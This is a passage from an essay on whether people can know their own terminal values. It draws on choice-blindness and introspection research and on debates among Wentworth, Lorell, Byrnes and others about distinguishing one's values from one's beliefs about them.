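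The experiment tested people's reports of a preference and of their reasons for it, when little depended on the choice. *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) found the same effect among supermarket shoppers. The researchers asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the samples before asking them to try their favourite again and explain the choice. Shoppers noticed no more than about a third of the switches. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that making the choice about themselves made no difference to how often young people noticed a switch.

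### Defending the opposite moral view

The experiment that comes closest to testing terminal values is *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012). The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale of 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, such as that a society should put its citizens' personal integrity above their welfare. The others rated statements on topical issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

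The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper with some of the statements over the first page. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and came off, exposing reversed versions of those statements. Someone who had given a 9 to forbidding surveillance now seemed to have given a 9 to permitting it. The researchers asked participants to read three of the statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings.

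Participants noticed 34 per cent of the reversed principles and 49 per cent of the reversed issues at the time. The figures rose to 44 and 50 per cent when the researchers included those who later said they had felt something was wrong. In all, 69 per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants noticed reversals of their strong opinions somewhat more often, but still missed 31 per cent of the reversals where they had chosen a 1 or a 9. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general noticed no more reversals than anyone else.

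These were reports of value judgements and the reasons for them, but they are less alarming than they may seem, partly because many of the questions were about which of two good things matters more. A woman may value both personal integrity and welfare for their own sake, and could sincerely argue for putting either first. If she accepts the reversed statement, she has misreported how she ranks the two, but she may still be right that she values both. People also have good reason to trust a form they have just filled in. Hall and colleagues point out that many people who noticed the reversal assumed they had misread the question or ticked the wrong end of the scale.

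Some participants may also have noticed and been too polite to object. Hall and colleagues doubt that this happened often, because people seemed surprised when they learned about the trick. An Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they gave no sign of noticing, so they may have been partly aware that something was wrong.

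### How long a false answer lasts

People who defend a choice they didn't make may go on to prefer it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested this with 40 people, each in a single session, using the card trick with faces. Participants later chose again from the same pairs. They repeated their original choice 93 per cent of the time when there had been no swap, 57 per cent of the time after a swap, and 44 per cent of the time after a swap they hadn't noticed. They also gave the faces they had originally rejected higher ratings for attractiveness than they otherwise would have.

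Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a similar experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. The swaps shifted people's ratings on the same day, but the effect had disappeared when 25 of them rated the faces again about 16 days later.

The effect lasted longer with political attitudes. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people in a first experiment and 232 in a second to mark on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant, after the software had moved two of them to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. They answered the same questions again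 a few minutes later and about a week after that.

The table shows how far their answers shifted towards the false ones, in points on a 100-point scale. The first and third rows compare altered answers with unaltered ones. The other two compare altered answers that people accepted with altered answers they corrected.

| Answers | Same session | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, all altered | 12.8 | 4.6 |
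| Experiment 1, accepted | 21.6 | 13.3 |
| Experiment 2, all altered | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| Experiment 2, accepted | 20.9 | 13.8 |

A week later, 41 per cent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original. But people were more likely to accept a false answer if they had been unsure of the true one, so the accepted answers may already have been easier to shift. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so the rows for all altered answers give a fairer estimate of the trick's effect. After a week, that effect was real but modest, at about five to seven points.

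Strandberg and colleagues also asked half the participants to explain their answers and half just to confirm them. When people accepted a false answer as their own, their immediate shift in attitude was about ten points larger if they had given reasons, which suggests that they had talked themselves into the new view. But people who had to give reasons also corrected more of the false answers, so those who still accepted them may have been less committed from the start. With the corrected answers included, giving reasons made little difference. People who talked for longer about an answer they had accepted also didn't shift further. So the evidence that false feedback changes attitudes is stronger than the evidence that confabulating about it does.

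Evidence is mixed on whether altering people's answers changes how they intend to vote. Before a Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers on the issues dividing the two main coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Participants noticed no more than 22 per cent of the changes, and some then changed how they intended to vote. The Argentine study found no change in voting intentions.

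### Thinking about reasons before choosing

In the experiments so far, people gave their reasons after choosing. Wilson also studied what happens when people think about their reasons first. In 1991 he and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams that a consumer magazine's experts had ranked from very good to very bad. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The other students' ratings agreed fairly well with the experts', with an average correlation of 0.55. The average correlation was only 0.11 for the students who had analysed their reasons.

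This was a test of preferences, but the experts can't settle what a particular student likes. A 1993 study by Wilson and other colleagues avoided this problem by using people's own later opinions. Women chose a poster to take home from a set that included some humorous pictures as well as paintings by Monet and Van Gogh. About 36 per cent of those who had first analysed their reasons chose a humorous poster, compared with 5 per cent of the others. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice.

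Wilson proposed that people give whatever reasons are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit them. It is easier to say why a joke is funny than why one likes a Van Gogh. If that is right, someone who tries to find their terminal values by listing reasons could end up with the values that are easiest to defend. But these small studies were about jam and posters, which hardly anyone needs to think hard about. Someone choosing a career may forget something important if they don't think through their reasons.

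### Two answers to one question about a bet

In some cases, it isn't clear that there is a settled preference for people to report. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets like these:

- Bet P gives a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- Bet $ gives a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

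The P bet pays $3.95 on average and the $ bet pays $3.94. Later, the students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 asked for more money for the $ bet in every pair in which they had chosen the P bet.

Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but would sell the P bet for $4 and asks $6 for the $ bet. If the prices show what the bets are worth to her, she likes the $ bet as much as $6 and the P bet as much as $4. Since she prefers $6 to $4, transitivity implies that she should prefer the $ bet, but she chose the P bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, while people choosing pay more attention to the chance of winning. They found the same pattern in 1973 among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists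 David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result, but confirmed it in 1979.

These experiments tested preferences without asking for explanations, so nobody confabulated. They count against the idea that a person always has a complete ranking that introspection could discover. To say that one method reveals the real preference and the other distorts it, we would need a reason to trust the first method more. Some people may have had no definite preference between the bets until someone asked, and the way they were asked may have helped create one.

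### Evidence that people do better

People can report more than the face experiments suggest if researchers help them. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with swapped photographs, but for some choices an interviewer guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. The researchers agreed with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but concluded that they can become aware of it with the right kind of attention.

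This is good evidence that people can remember much more about their choices than they usually report, but weaker evidence that they know why they made those choices. Someone can notice that she is holding the wrong photograph just by remembering the one she chose, even if she has no idea why she chose it.

Detection rates also depend on when researchers ask. In Singapore, participants noticed 17 per cent of swaps at the time. By the end, after a general question about problems with the task, 75 per cent of participants had reported at least one swap. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these people may have been guessing or confabulating.

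Adam Morris and colleagues, in work from 2023, tested reports about causes more directly. They studied people choosing between options with several features and compared their accounts of how they chose with statistical models of their choices. The accounts were often fairly accurate. The choices they studied were closer to everyday life than those in the stocking study, because people looking for a flat know that they are comparing rent and location, but few have ever considered whether they prefer things on the right.

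### People as interpreters of themselves

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has a theory that would explain many of these mistakes. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people have no direct access to their own judgements, decisions and desires. They are directly aware only of sensory states, such as sights, bodily feelings, mental images and words they say silently to themselves. To find out what they want, they interpret this evidence, along with their behaviour and situation, using the same abilities they use to understand other people. They do this so quickly that they don't notice they are doing it.

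Quassim Cassam defends a similar view in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014). He argues that people usually learn about their attitudes by inference, using their passing thoughts and emotional reactions as evidence as well as their behaviour. Katherine made this kind of inference when she concluded from her feelings about baby clothes that she wanted another child. Cassam is especially interested in what he calls substantial self-knowledge, such as knowing one's character, one's values or what would make one happy. This knowledge takes effort to acquire, and people can easily be wrong about these things.

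On this theory, a shopper explaining why she chose some stockings knows which pair she picked and that people usually choose stockings for their quality. She doesn't remember thinking about position, so she says that the knit was better. An outsider with the same information would probably give the same reason. Nisbett and Wilson found evidence of this when they had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said that it had increased the effect. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same thing. So the readers seem to have relied on a common idea of what makes a story moving rather than on any special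 knowledge of their own reactions.

The theory also explains choice blindness. Someone holding a photograph she believes she chose has strong evidence that she liked it, so she looks for something to like. If she later remembers choosing it, she has some evidence that she finds that face attractive. *Depolarizing American voters* uses the same idea to explain why false feedback made US voters see themselves, at least briefly, as more open to both candidates. They seem to have looked at their supposed answers and inferred what sort of voter would give those answers.

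People also use their own movements as evidence of what they want. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people would confidently reject the face they wanted if they seemed to have reached it by the wrong action, and that this later changed their preferences. If participants had known directly which face they wanted, they should have accepted it regardless of the action.

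But the theory may claim too much. A person could have direct access to some attitudes and interpret herself only when that access fails, as it might when a researcher swaps a photograph. Carruthers objects that people who confabulate don't notice that they have switched methods. He gets some support from the raters, who found no difference between true and false explanations. But people could use both methods without being able to tell which one they are using, and the participants who remembered the smiling woman still knew something about their actual choice. The evidence seems to show that people often interpret themselves, but not that this is their only way of knowing their attitudes.

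Moran's view that people can know an attitude by making up their minds suggests another explanation. Someone who reads that she supports email surveillance may think about terrorism and decide that surveillance is justified after all. She would then be right about what she believes now, even though she is wrong about what she believed a few minutes earlier. That would explain why some of the changes in political attitudes lasted a week.

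### Doubts about present experience

Carruthers assumes that people have good access to their feelings and mental images, which they can then interpret. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people often misjudge their current conscious experience, including these feelings and images, even when they reflect calmly and carefully. He explicitly separates these judgements from judgements about motives and the causes of choices, which philosophers and psychologists already doubted.

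One of his examples is vision. Most people think they see a fairly large area clearly at any moment, such as a square foot of their desk. But they can make out fine detail only in an area about as wide as a thumbnail at arm's length. If someone looks straight ahead and slowly brings a playing card in from the side, they have to bring it almost to the centre before they can tell a jack from a queen. Schwitzgebel admits that this test measures what people can detect, and that their experience could still be clear over a wider area. But after practising attending to things they aren't looking at, most of the people he has talked to decide that their visual experience is clear only in a tiny, moving area. They were wrong either before or after the exercise, and both times they were trying hard to get it right.

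He argues similarly about thinking. At a seminar in 2002, 17 philosophers said that thinking feels like something beyond any images and inner speech, while eight disagreed. Unless the two groups had very different minds, some of them were wrong about their own everyday experience.

Emotions are even harder to introspect accurately. Schwitzgebel says that when his wife tells him he seems angry about doing the dishes, he looks inward, finds no anger and denies it. He thinks she is usually right, because she reads his face better than he introspects. He suspects that most people also have a poor idea of what brings them pleasure.

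In *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, a reply to Schwitzgebel's later book *Perplexities of Consciousness* (2011), Declan Smithies accepts for the sake of argument that introspection is unreliable. He distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people have introspective justification to believe they are having an experience when, and only when, they are having it. The second is that they actually form that justified belief. Schwitzgebel's examples count against the second claim, but Smithies thinks they don't refute the first.

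In Smithies's example, someone threatens you with a red-hot poker but then touches your neck with an ice cube, and you believe that you feel burning heat. The sensation of cold justifies you in believing that your neck feels cold, but you don't base your belief on it. Smithies calls this a basing error. Perception also allows what he calls brute errors, where a person responds properly to misleading evidence, such as a convincing illusion. He thinks introspection can't go wrong in that way, because the evidence for an experience is the experience itself.

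Even if Smithies is right, his argument doesn't extend to terminal values. Mara's elation is an experience, so on his view it justifies her in believing that she is elated. But a terminal value is a lasting state that persists even while she sleeps and affects what she does over many years. It isn't identical with any single feeling, so she could respond properly to everything she feels and still be wrong about what she values.

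Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't apply directly to terminal values either. His examples are about what people are experiencing now, and someone could misjudge how much of the desk looks clear but still know that they love their children. The argument bears on values only if people use their present feelings to find out what they value. They often do, as Michelle did when she enjoyed saving a tree and decided to work with living things. If people misjudge such feelings, or what the feelings are about, they may draw the wrong conclusions about their values.

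### What follows for terminal values

None of these experiments asked people what they want for its own sake and then checked whether their answers were right. Such a check would be hard, because researchers have no record of a person's terminal values comparable to the original photograph.

The experiments also don't show that people are usually wrong about what they want. When nobody interfered, participants chose the same face again 93 per cent of the time, and their political answers hardly changed in a week. People have also had years to learn whether they love their children, compared with the few seconds they spend on a photograph. If they learn about their values by interpreting themselves, we should expect them to do better with more evidence.

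The results matter more when a person claims to want something for its own sake. Mara can be almost certain that she wants her patients to live. But to call this a terminal value, she has to claim that she would still want it if it led to nothing else, including her father's approval. That claim is partly about what sustains her desire, so it is more like the shoppers' explanations than their choice of stockings. "I want to save lives" is also the answer most people would expect from a surgeon. She might give it because it is true or because it is the obvious explanation for her career.

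She can do better than the shoppers by collecting other evidence, such as how she feels after an operation her father never hears about. She could also ask a friend, who may be less tempted to think well of her motives. Either could mislead her. Friends, for example, also rely on common assumptions about surgeons.

Mara may also be like the students who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Suppose she says in the operating theatre that her patients matter more to her than her father's approval, says the opposite while waiting for him to answer the phone, and acts accordingly each time. She may value both for their own sake without having a settled ranking. In that case, she could learn through better introspection that she is divided, but not which matters more.

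## Mistaking a description of one's values for the values themselves

Mara thinks of herself as a surgeon who wants to save lives for its own sake and no longer needs her father's approval. These beliefs describe her values but are distinct from them, and they can be wrong, out of date or too vague to use.

Describing one's values inaccurately is an ordinary mistake. People make a further mistake when they treat the description as the values themselves, so that nothing they feel or do could count against it. Imagine a man who has called himself a chess player since he was twelve. He hasn't looked forward to a game for two years, and he is relieved when his opponent cancels. But he still goes to the club every Thursday, turning down other invitations, because he believes he loves chess.

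People can also mistake a social script for one of their own values. A young lawyer works towards becoming a partner because everyone she trained with talks about it, but when she pictures the job, she finds nothing in it that she wants. Others describe a means as an end. A man who says he values punctuality for its own sake moves to a country where nobody minds waiting. Within a month he is late for everything and doesn't care, because he had only wanted to avoid annoying people.

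### Feelings as evidence

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell tried to explain how people find such mistakes. People often say that they thought they wanted something until they got it, which suggests that they have beliefs about their values and revise those beliefs when they get new evidence. Wentworth and Lorell say that this evidence comes from reward, roughly the brain's signals that something is good or bad, which people feel as pleasure, disgust and so on. They think the brain uses reward to work out what the person values, and that reward and value are different things.

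In the main example, someone imagines eating ant larvae and feels disgusted. This person may really disvalue the food, or the disgust may just be a reflex against putting insects in one's mouth.

We can make up some numbers to see how much the disgust should count. Suppose the person starts with a probability of 0.5 that they disvalue the food. If they do, they are certain to feel disgust, and if they don't, they have a 0.1 chance of feeling it anyway. After feeling disgust, the probability that they disvalue the food is:

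(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5 / 0.55 ≈ 0.91

Now suppose they know about the reflex, which would give them a 0.8 chance of feeling disgust even if they didn't disvalue the food:

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56

Statisticians call this explaining away. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, but weaker evidence for someone who knows the sprinklers were on. The disgust is still slight evidence that the person would dislike the larvae, and the reflex is no evidence that they would like them. The person would have to try some to find out.

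One objection is that tasting the larvae would teach them about the food, not about their values. If they have always wanted tasty food, they have only discovered a new means of getting it, as Alfred did when he learned that his puppy was a robot. The objection is fair, but the same method could apply to terminal values. The lawyer's boredom when she imagines being a partner is some evidence that she doesn't want to be one for its own sake.

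A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the reflex and the value as separate causes of the disgust. Someone could say that the reflex is part of disvaluing insects as food, which would leave nothing to explain away. So people have to decide which of their reactions express their values before they can use the method.

Wentworth and Lorell also present their account as a way for evidence to cross the gap between "is" and "ought". But if it works, people can use evidence to learn what they value, which is a fact about them. Hume could accept all of this and still deny that they had learned what they ought to value.

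### What the map is a map of

To say that a map is wrong, we need to know what would make it right. There are several candidates, and they disagree about someone as ordinary as a smoker who says he wants to quit:

| What "values" means | What the smoker values |
|---|---|
| Stated preference | Quitting, because that is what he says he wants |
| Revealed preference | Smoking, because that is what he does |
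| Reward | Smoking, whenever a cigarette feels good |
| Reflective endorsement | Quitting, because he would rather not have the urge |
| The pattern that best summarises his rewards | Whichever of these best fits his feelings over a long period |

In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes says that the way to learn people's values is to ask them and write down the answer. He calls whatever else motivates them their desires. On this definition, a man can value being a good friend and still be a bad one. But Byrnes says we should then expect him to feel guilty, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. If he does none of these, he was lying or confused when he said he valued it. So even on this definition, a person's statement doesn't completely settle what they value.

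Byrnes also explains why sincere statements tend to be flattering. When the smoker says he is going to quit, he is deciding only whether to say it. He is thinking about how he will sound to the listener, while quitting is something vague in the future. His statement may therefore be better evidence of how he likes to see himself than of what he will do.

Revealed preference has a different problem, because people with different values can make the same choices, as Ben and Cara did. If people valued reward itself, they would gladly take a drug that made them feel wonderful while everything they cared about fell apart, but many would refuse. Reflective endorsement fits the smoker better, but people can be wrong about what they endorse, and Carlsmith doubts that desires about desires should always outrank other desires.

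Wentworth and Lorell offer the last candidate. They imagine a television showing pictures of a strange object that a computer program made up. The object doesn't exist, but a shiny spot on it stays in the same place from one picture to the next. Anyone who assumes the pictures show a single object can describe them more briefly and predict the next one better. Readers can discover things about Harry Potter in the same way, although he doesn't exist either.

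Wentworth and Lorell think values are real in the sense that a person's feelings follow a pattern that can be summarised. Suppose a woman enjoys seeing her sister, worries when her sister is ill and is delighted when her sister finds a job. "She loves her sister" summarises all these feelings and predicts how she would feel if her sister's flat flooded. If her feelings followed no pattern, no summary would help, and she would have no values to describe. They accept that real people's rewards could turn out to have no pattern.

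### Changed values and changed beliefs

The account also helps us distinguish a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about those values, because we can ask whether the new description also fits their earlier feelings. Wentworth and Lorell say that ageing and pregnancy change what people find rewarding, so it makes sense to say their values change. But suppose someone believes they value power, even at some cost to other people. When they get a chance to take it, they feel much more squeamish about stepping on others than they expected. If they would have felt this way all along, only their beliefs have changed.

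The chess player can also ask whether his values have changed or whether he was wrong about them all along. If he used to lie awake replaying games with delight, he has stopped loving chess and his description of his values is out of date. If he always found the games a strain and enjoyed the walk home with his friends, the description was wrong from the start. He may find it hard to tell which is true, because someone who is bored with chess may also have trouble remembering how much he used to enjoy it.

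Some changes fit both descriptions. Rats that normally dislike salt come to like it when they are short of it. We could say that their values change, but a reader of the essay thought it better to say that they always valued keeping their bodies in balance. Wentworth and Lorell's test favours the reader's description if it summarises the rats' rewards more briefly. But we could try to redescribe almost any change in values as a constant value, for example by saying that the chess player has always valued chess before forty and quiet evenings after it. To rule this out, we need a measure of how complicated a value is, and different measures might give different answers. Maurice's defenders faced a similar problem when they counted "home" as two different outcomes.

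A person's rewards can also be misleading. If half of a television screen suddenly turns blue, viewers assume the set is faulty, not that half the object on screen has become a blue square. Wentworth and Lorell treat the rush from a drug the same way. They know drugs interfere with rewards, so they don't conclude that the drug has revealed a new value.

In the discussion of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Byrnes replied that some people just say they love the drug. He thinks people describe the craving as something they want if they like the idea of themselves taking the drug, and as an intrusion if they dislike it. The same person can switch between the two. Someone who takes an allergy pill may at first resent the tiredness for getting in the way of work, then stop caring about work and just want to sleep.

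Byrnes seems right that the feelings alone don't show which of them to discount. Wentworth accepts that a person's rewards may not settle every question about their values. He compares this to estimating the temperature of a gas, which would remain slightly uncertain even if we knew how fast every particle was moving. But the uncertainty about values can be much larger. Two people with similar feelings could disagree about whether to spend their lives in a machine that gave them blissful illusions, which is a disagreement about nearly everything that matters to them.

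### Values in the questions people ask

Some values may not show up in a person's statements or feelings. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that values can also lie in how people divide up their options. Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household that kept meat and dairy separate. She is now an atheist and gives the rule no weight in her opinions or emotions. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" instead of "spicy or mild?", and she sometimes eats something different as a result. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent, because part of her old value survives in the question she asks.

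Aronowitz has a good explanation for this. People use their categories to organise their memories and plans, so redrawing them every time their values changed would take a lot of effort. Categories also have sources other than a person's current values. French speakers watching films of people moving around were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which fits a difference between the two languages.

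But the film study also counts against treating these categories as values, since nobody would infer that French speakers care more about changes of direction. A way of categorizing things can affect what people notice and do without being something they value. If Masha could switch to "spicy or mild?" without any sense of loss, it seems more natural to say that only a habit remains from her old value.

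Aronowitz's view also affects what people should change. Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. But when he buys windows, he compares only single and double glazing, even though he knows a visible coating would protect birds better. On the usual view, he values birds and has thought badly about windows. Aronowitz says he is ambivalent, so he could become consistent either by changing how he thinks about windows or by caring less about birds. Conversely, Zaid picks up a birdwatcher's way of seeing things from his brother. Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure other people will find this intuitive. Zaid could become just as consistent by dropping the habit.

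These categories are useful evidence of a person's values, even if they aren't values themselves. Hamza would learn more about how much birds matter to him from which questions occur to him in the window shop than from asking himself whether he loves birds.

### Whether there is always something to find

Byrnes's main objection to Wentworth and Lorell is that desires shift as people learn and think but may never converge, whereas the idea of a map suggests that people gradually discover fixed values. He contrasts people with an imaginary being that likes certain mathematical axioms and whatever follows from them. There is a definite answer to which statements that being would like after enough thought. But when people come to like a new way of thinking, they use it to judge their next thoughts, so they might end up with different values depending on where they began, or keep cycling through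 the same ones.

Wentworth replied that their claim was about how the brain works. In his view, the brain treats a person's values as something real to learn about, but that doesn't guarantee that they are real. He compares the brain to a program that is certain it is inside a simple computer game but actually receives images from a webcam. The program would keep learning about objects in the game, although there were none in front of it.

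This reply is a large concession. If people would talk about discovering their values whether or not they had any, such talk is weak evidence that they have them. But people can be right or wrong about a pattern in their feelings even if it won't last. The chess player's old love of chess was real, although it ended. Byrnes's objection is more damaging to the idea that reflection brings everyone closer to a final set of values that was there all along.

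Economists face a similar question about preferences. When people choose inconsistently, many behavioural economists treat some choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes everyone has a perfectly rational agent inside them, trapped in a psychological shell.

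One of their examples is an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given a mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Being told that one owns a mug isn't a good reason to value it more than twice as much. But this doesn't show whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 was too low.

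Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with no limits on his attention, knowledge, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but he may still find that neither is better overall. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently. Infante and colleagues think he could act on that feeling without any error of reasoning, so asking what SuperReasoner would choose doesn't reveal a stable preference hidden inside Joe.

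They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If several companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks an expensive tariff because the prices are confusing, we can safely assume the customer wanted to pay less. Their argument applies to cases like cake and fruit, where nothing comparable settles which choice is correct.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, considers a way to keep the economists' method without the inner agent. They could say that purified preferences are the ones people ought to have, given what they care about. Thoma replies that people's desires may be too vague to determine a single set. Suppose someone is choosing between three flats:

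| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

If they always prefer the flat that wins on more counts, they prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E. Thoma grants that a rational person should break this circle, but they could break it in several places, as Maurice could. Until they decide where, there may be no fact about which consistent ranking is theirs.

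A description of someone's values can also go wrong by being more precise than the values themselves. If someone choosing a flat writes that nature matters to them exactly twice as much as a short commute, they may be making up the number. They can still be right or wrong about other things, such as whether they care about nature at all.

### What people feel and what they endorse

In 2025, Wentworth returned to the subject in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, which is mainly about mistaking social scripts for values. He suggests that people look for their values by imagining things and noticing which give them a feeling of longing, or "yumminess". He contrasts values with "Goodness", his term for the messages people spread about what others should value. Children learn from these messages that they should share their toys and obey their teachers, whether or not they want to.

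Wentworth thinks people should eventually reject Goodness as a package and keep the parts that serve their values. He doesn't recommend ignoring it completely, and gives the example of Albert, who does whatever appeals to him at the moment and ends up broke, or shut out of communities where people trust each other. In a follow-up, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), he compares rejecting Goodness to giving up a religion without taking up theft and murder. A reader doubted that people could pick out the good parts so easily.

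Social messages can also become part of what a person values. In the discussion of *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Byrnes describes a 12-year-old girl who loves a style of clothes because older girls and celebrities wear it, but rolls her eyes when her parents tell her to be kind. Both ideas came from other people, but she has adopted only the first. Wentworth agrees that the style is one of her values if the clothes themselves excite her. If only the thought of being liked excites her, she values being liked instead. This is a good test, and we could also use it to find out whether Mara wants to save lives or to please her father.

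Another reader believes in helping sick friends, but when he thinks about buying groceries and leaving them at a friend's door, he feels no longing and is mostly annoyed. Shopping is only a means, so a better test is to imagine his friend getting better. But he might feel nothing about that either, and still go every time and be ashamed if he didn't. If a desire is a disposition to act, he wants to help, and Hume would have called this desire a calm passion. So longing seems to be good evidence that a person values something, but its absence is much weaker evidence that they don't.

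A critic also asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals but has learned from everyone around him that it is wrong. On Wentworth's view, torture is one of the sadist's values and the prohibition is only Goodness. Wentworth replied that the sadist would have a practical reason to stop, since he presumably wants to keep his friends. But he accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. Street would say much the same about a coherent Caligula. A value realist would say that such people could describe their values perfectly and still be wrong to have them.

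The sadist is also a problem for Wentworth's 2024 account of what people value. On that account, the sadist could treat his pleasure as a reflex, like disgust at insects, and conclude that he probably doesn't value cruelty. He could equally explain away his guilt as a product of his upbringing. He can't work out which feeling to discount from the feelings alone, so he needs something else, such as a view about which feeling he would rather be without.

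Another critic made a similar point by comparing a heroin addict with a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality. Both long for something that people around them disapprove of, and both may say they want to be rid of the longing. The critic thinks the addict is right about what he wants to want, while the gay man is wrong. Many people would agree, but they can't conclude this just from how strong each man's longing is. They also have to ask how each would see his desire if he were no longer ashamed of it.

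### Dismissing what people say they want

Someone who has learned that people misreport their values can make the opposite mistake and stop believing what people say they want. If a woman says she wants to spend Saturday doing a crossword in bed, her husband may tell her that she really wants to relax and should come to a spa. He has treated the crossword as a means to relaxation and replaced it with a means he likes better. She may want to relax, but she may also want to do the crossword for its own sake.

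The evidence about introspection doesn't support him, because it casts more doubt on people's explanations of their preferences than on the preferences they report. He would need a specific reason to doubt her, such as her complaints after every previous Saturday spent in bed.

People can also confuse a bad preference with a mistaken report. Infante and colleagues mention a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The parent may be right, but the child does want the chocolate and would enjoy it. It would be wrong to say that deep down the child wants a balanced diet.

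Suppose a friend of Mara's has read about choice blindness and tells her that she cares only about her father's approval. When Mara sits up all night with a patient, the friend says she is hoping her father will hear about it. When she cries over a patient her father will never hear about, the friend says she has internalised his expectations. Nothing could count as evidence against the friend's description of Mara's values, and the friend is treating that description as the values themselves.

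### When the map changes the values

Believing that one values something can help make it true. Byrnes points out that plans become more attractive when they fit how people like to see themselves. Someone who likes to see themselves as honest has an extra motive to return a lost wallet. People also act on what they believe they value, so someone who wrongly thinks they love opera may buy a season ticket and come to love it. In the experiments with false feedback, some people's political attitudes were still closer to the false answers a week later.

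Trying to bring one's desires into line with a stated value can also go wrong. Byrnes describes someone who makes a New Year's resolution to go to a cold, loud gym. If they keep thinking about the resolution and the gym together, the gym may become a little more appealing, but the resolution may become less appealing. Some desires hardly respond at all. Wentworth notes that when a society condemns homosexuality, gay men don't usually stop being attracted to men. They more often become ashamed or hide their feelings.

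If the opera-goer does come to love opera, their belief that they loved it was still false when they bought the ticket. This matters because they might otherwise have spent the money on something they already loved. If a description of someone's values becomes accurate, that doesn't show that it was accurate before, or that the new value is better than the old one.

### Mara's evenings

Mara has often felt flat when she couldn't reach her father after an operation, and she puts it down to tiredness. This is an attempt to explain the feeling away. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.5 that his approval matters to her. If it does, she has a 0.9 chance of feeling flat when he doesn't answer. If it doesn't, she is so tired that she still has a 0.7 chance of feeling flat. After one such evening, the probability that his approval matters is:

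(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.8 ≈ 0.56

So tiredness explains one flat evening quite well. But she is just as tired on the evenings when he does answer, and then she is usually elated. Suppose she has a 0.9 chance of feeling elated on those evenings if his approval matters, but only a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. After one evening of each kind, the probability is:

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.405 / 0.51 ≈ 0.79

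After three evenings of each kind, it is about 0.98, if we treat each evening as separate evidence. Tiredness can explain why she felt flat on a particular evening, but not why she feels flat mainly when her father doesn't answer.

This doesn't show that she wants her father's approval for its own sake, because she may want it as a sign that she is a good surgeon. It also doesn't show that she cares less about her patients. To find out whether she does, she would have to look at evenings when his approval wasn't at stake.

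Mara could correct her description of her values by saying that she still wants his approval but doesn't think it's worth wanting. This is less flattering than saying she has outgrown that desire, but it would help her predict how she will feel the next time he doesn't answer. It would also stop her from taking a job near him in the belief that his opinion no longer affects her.
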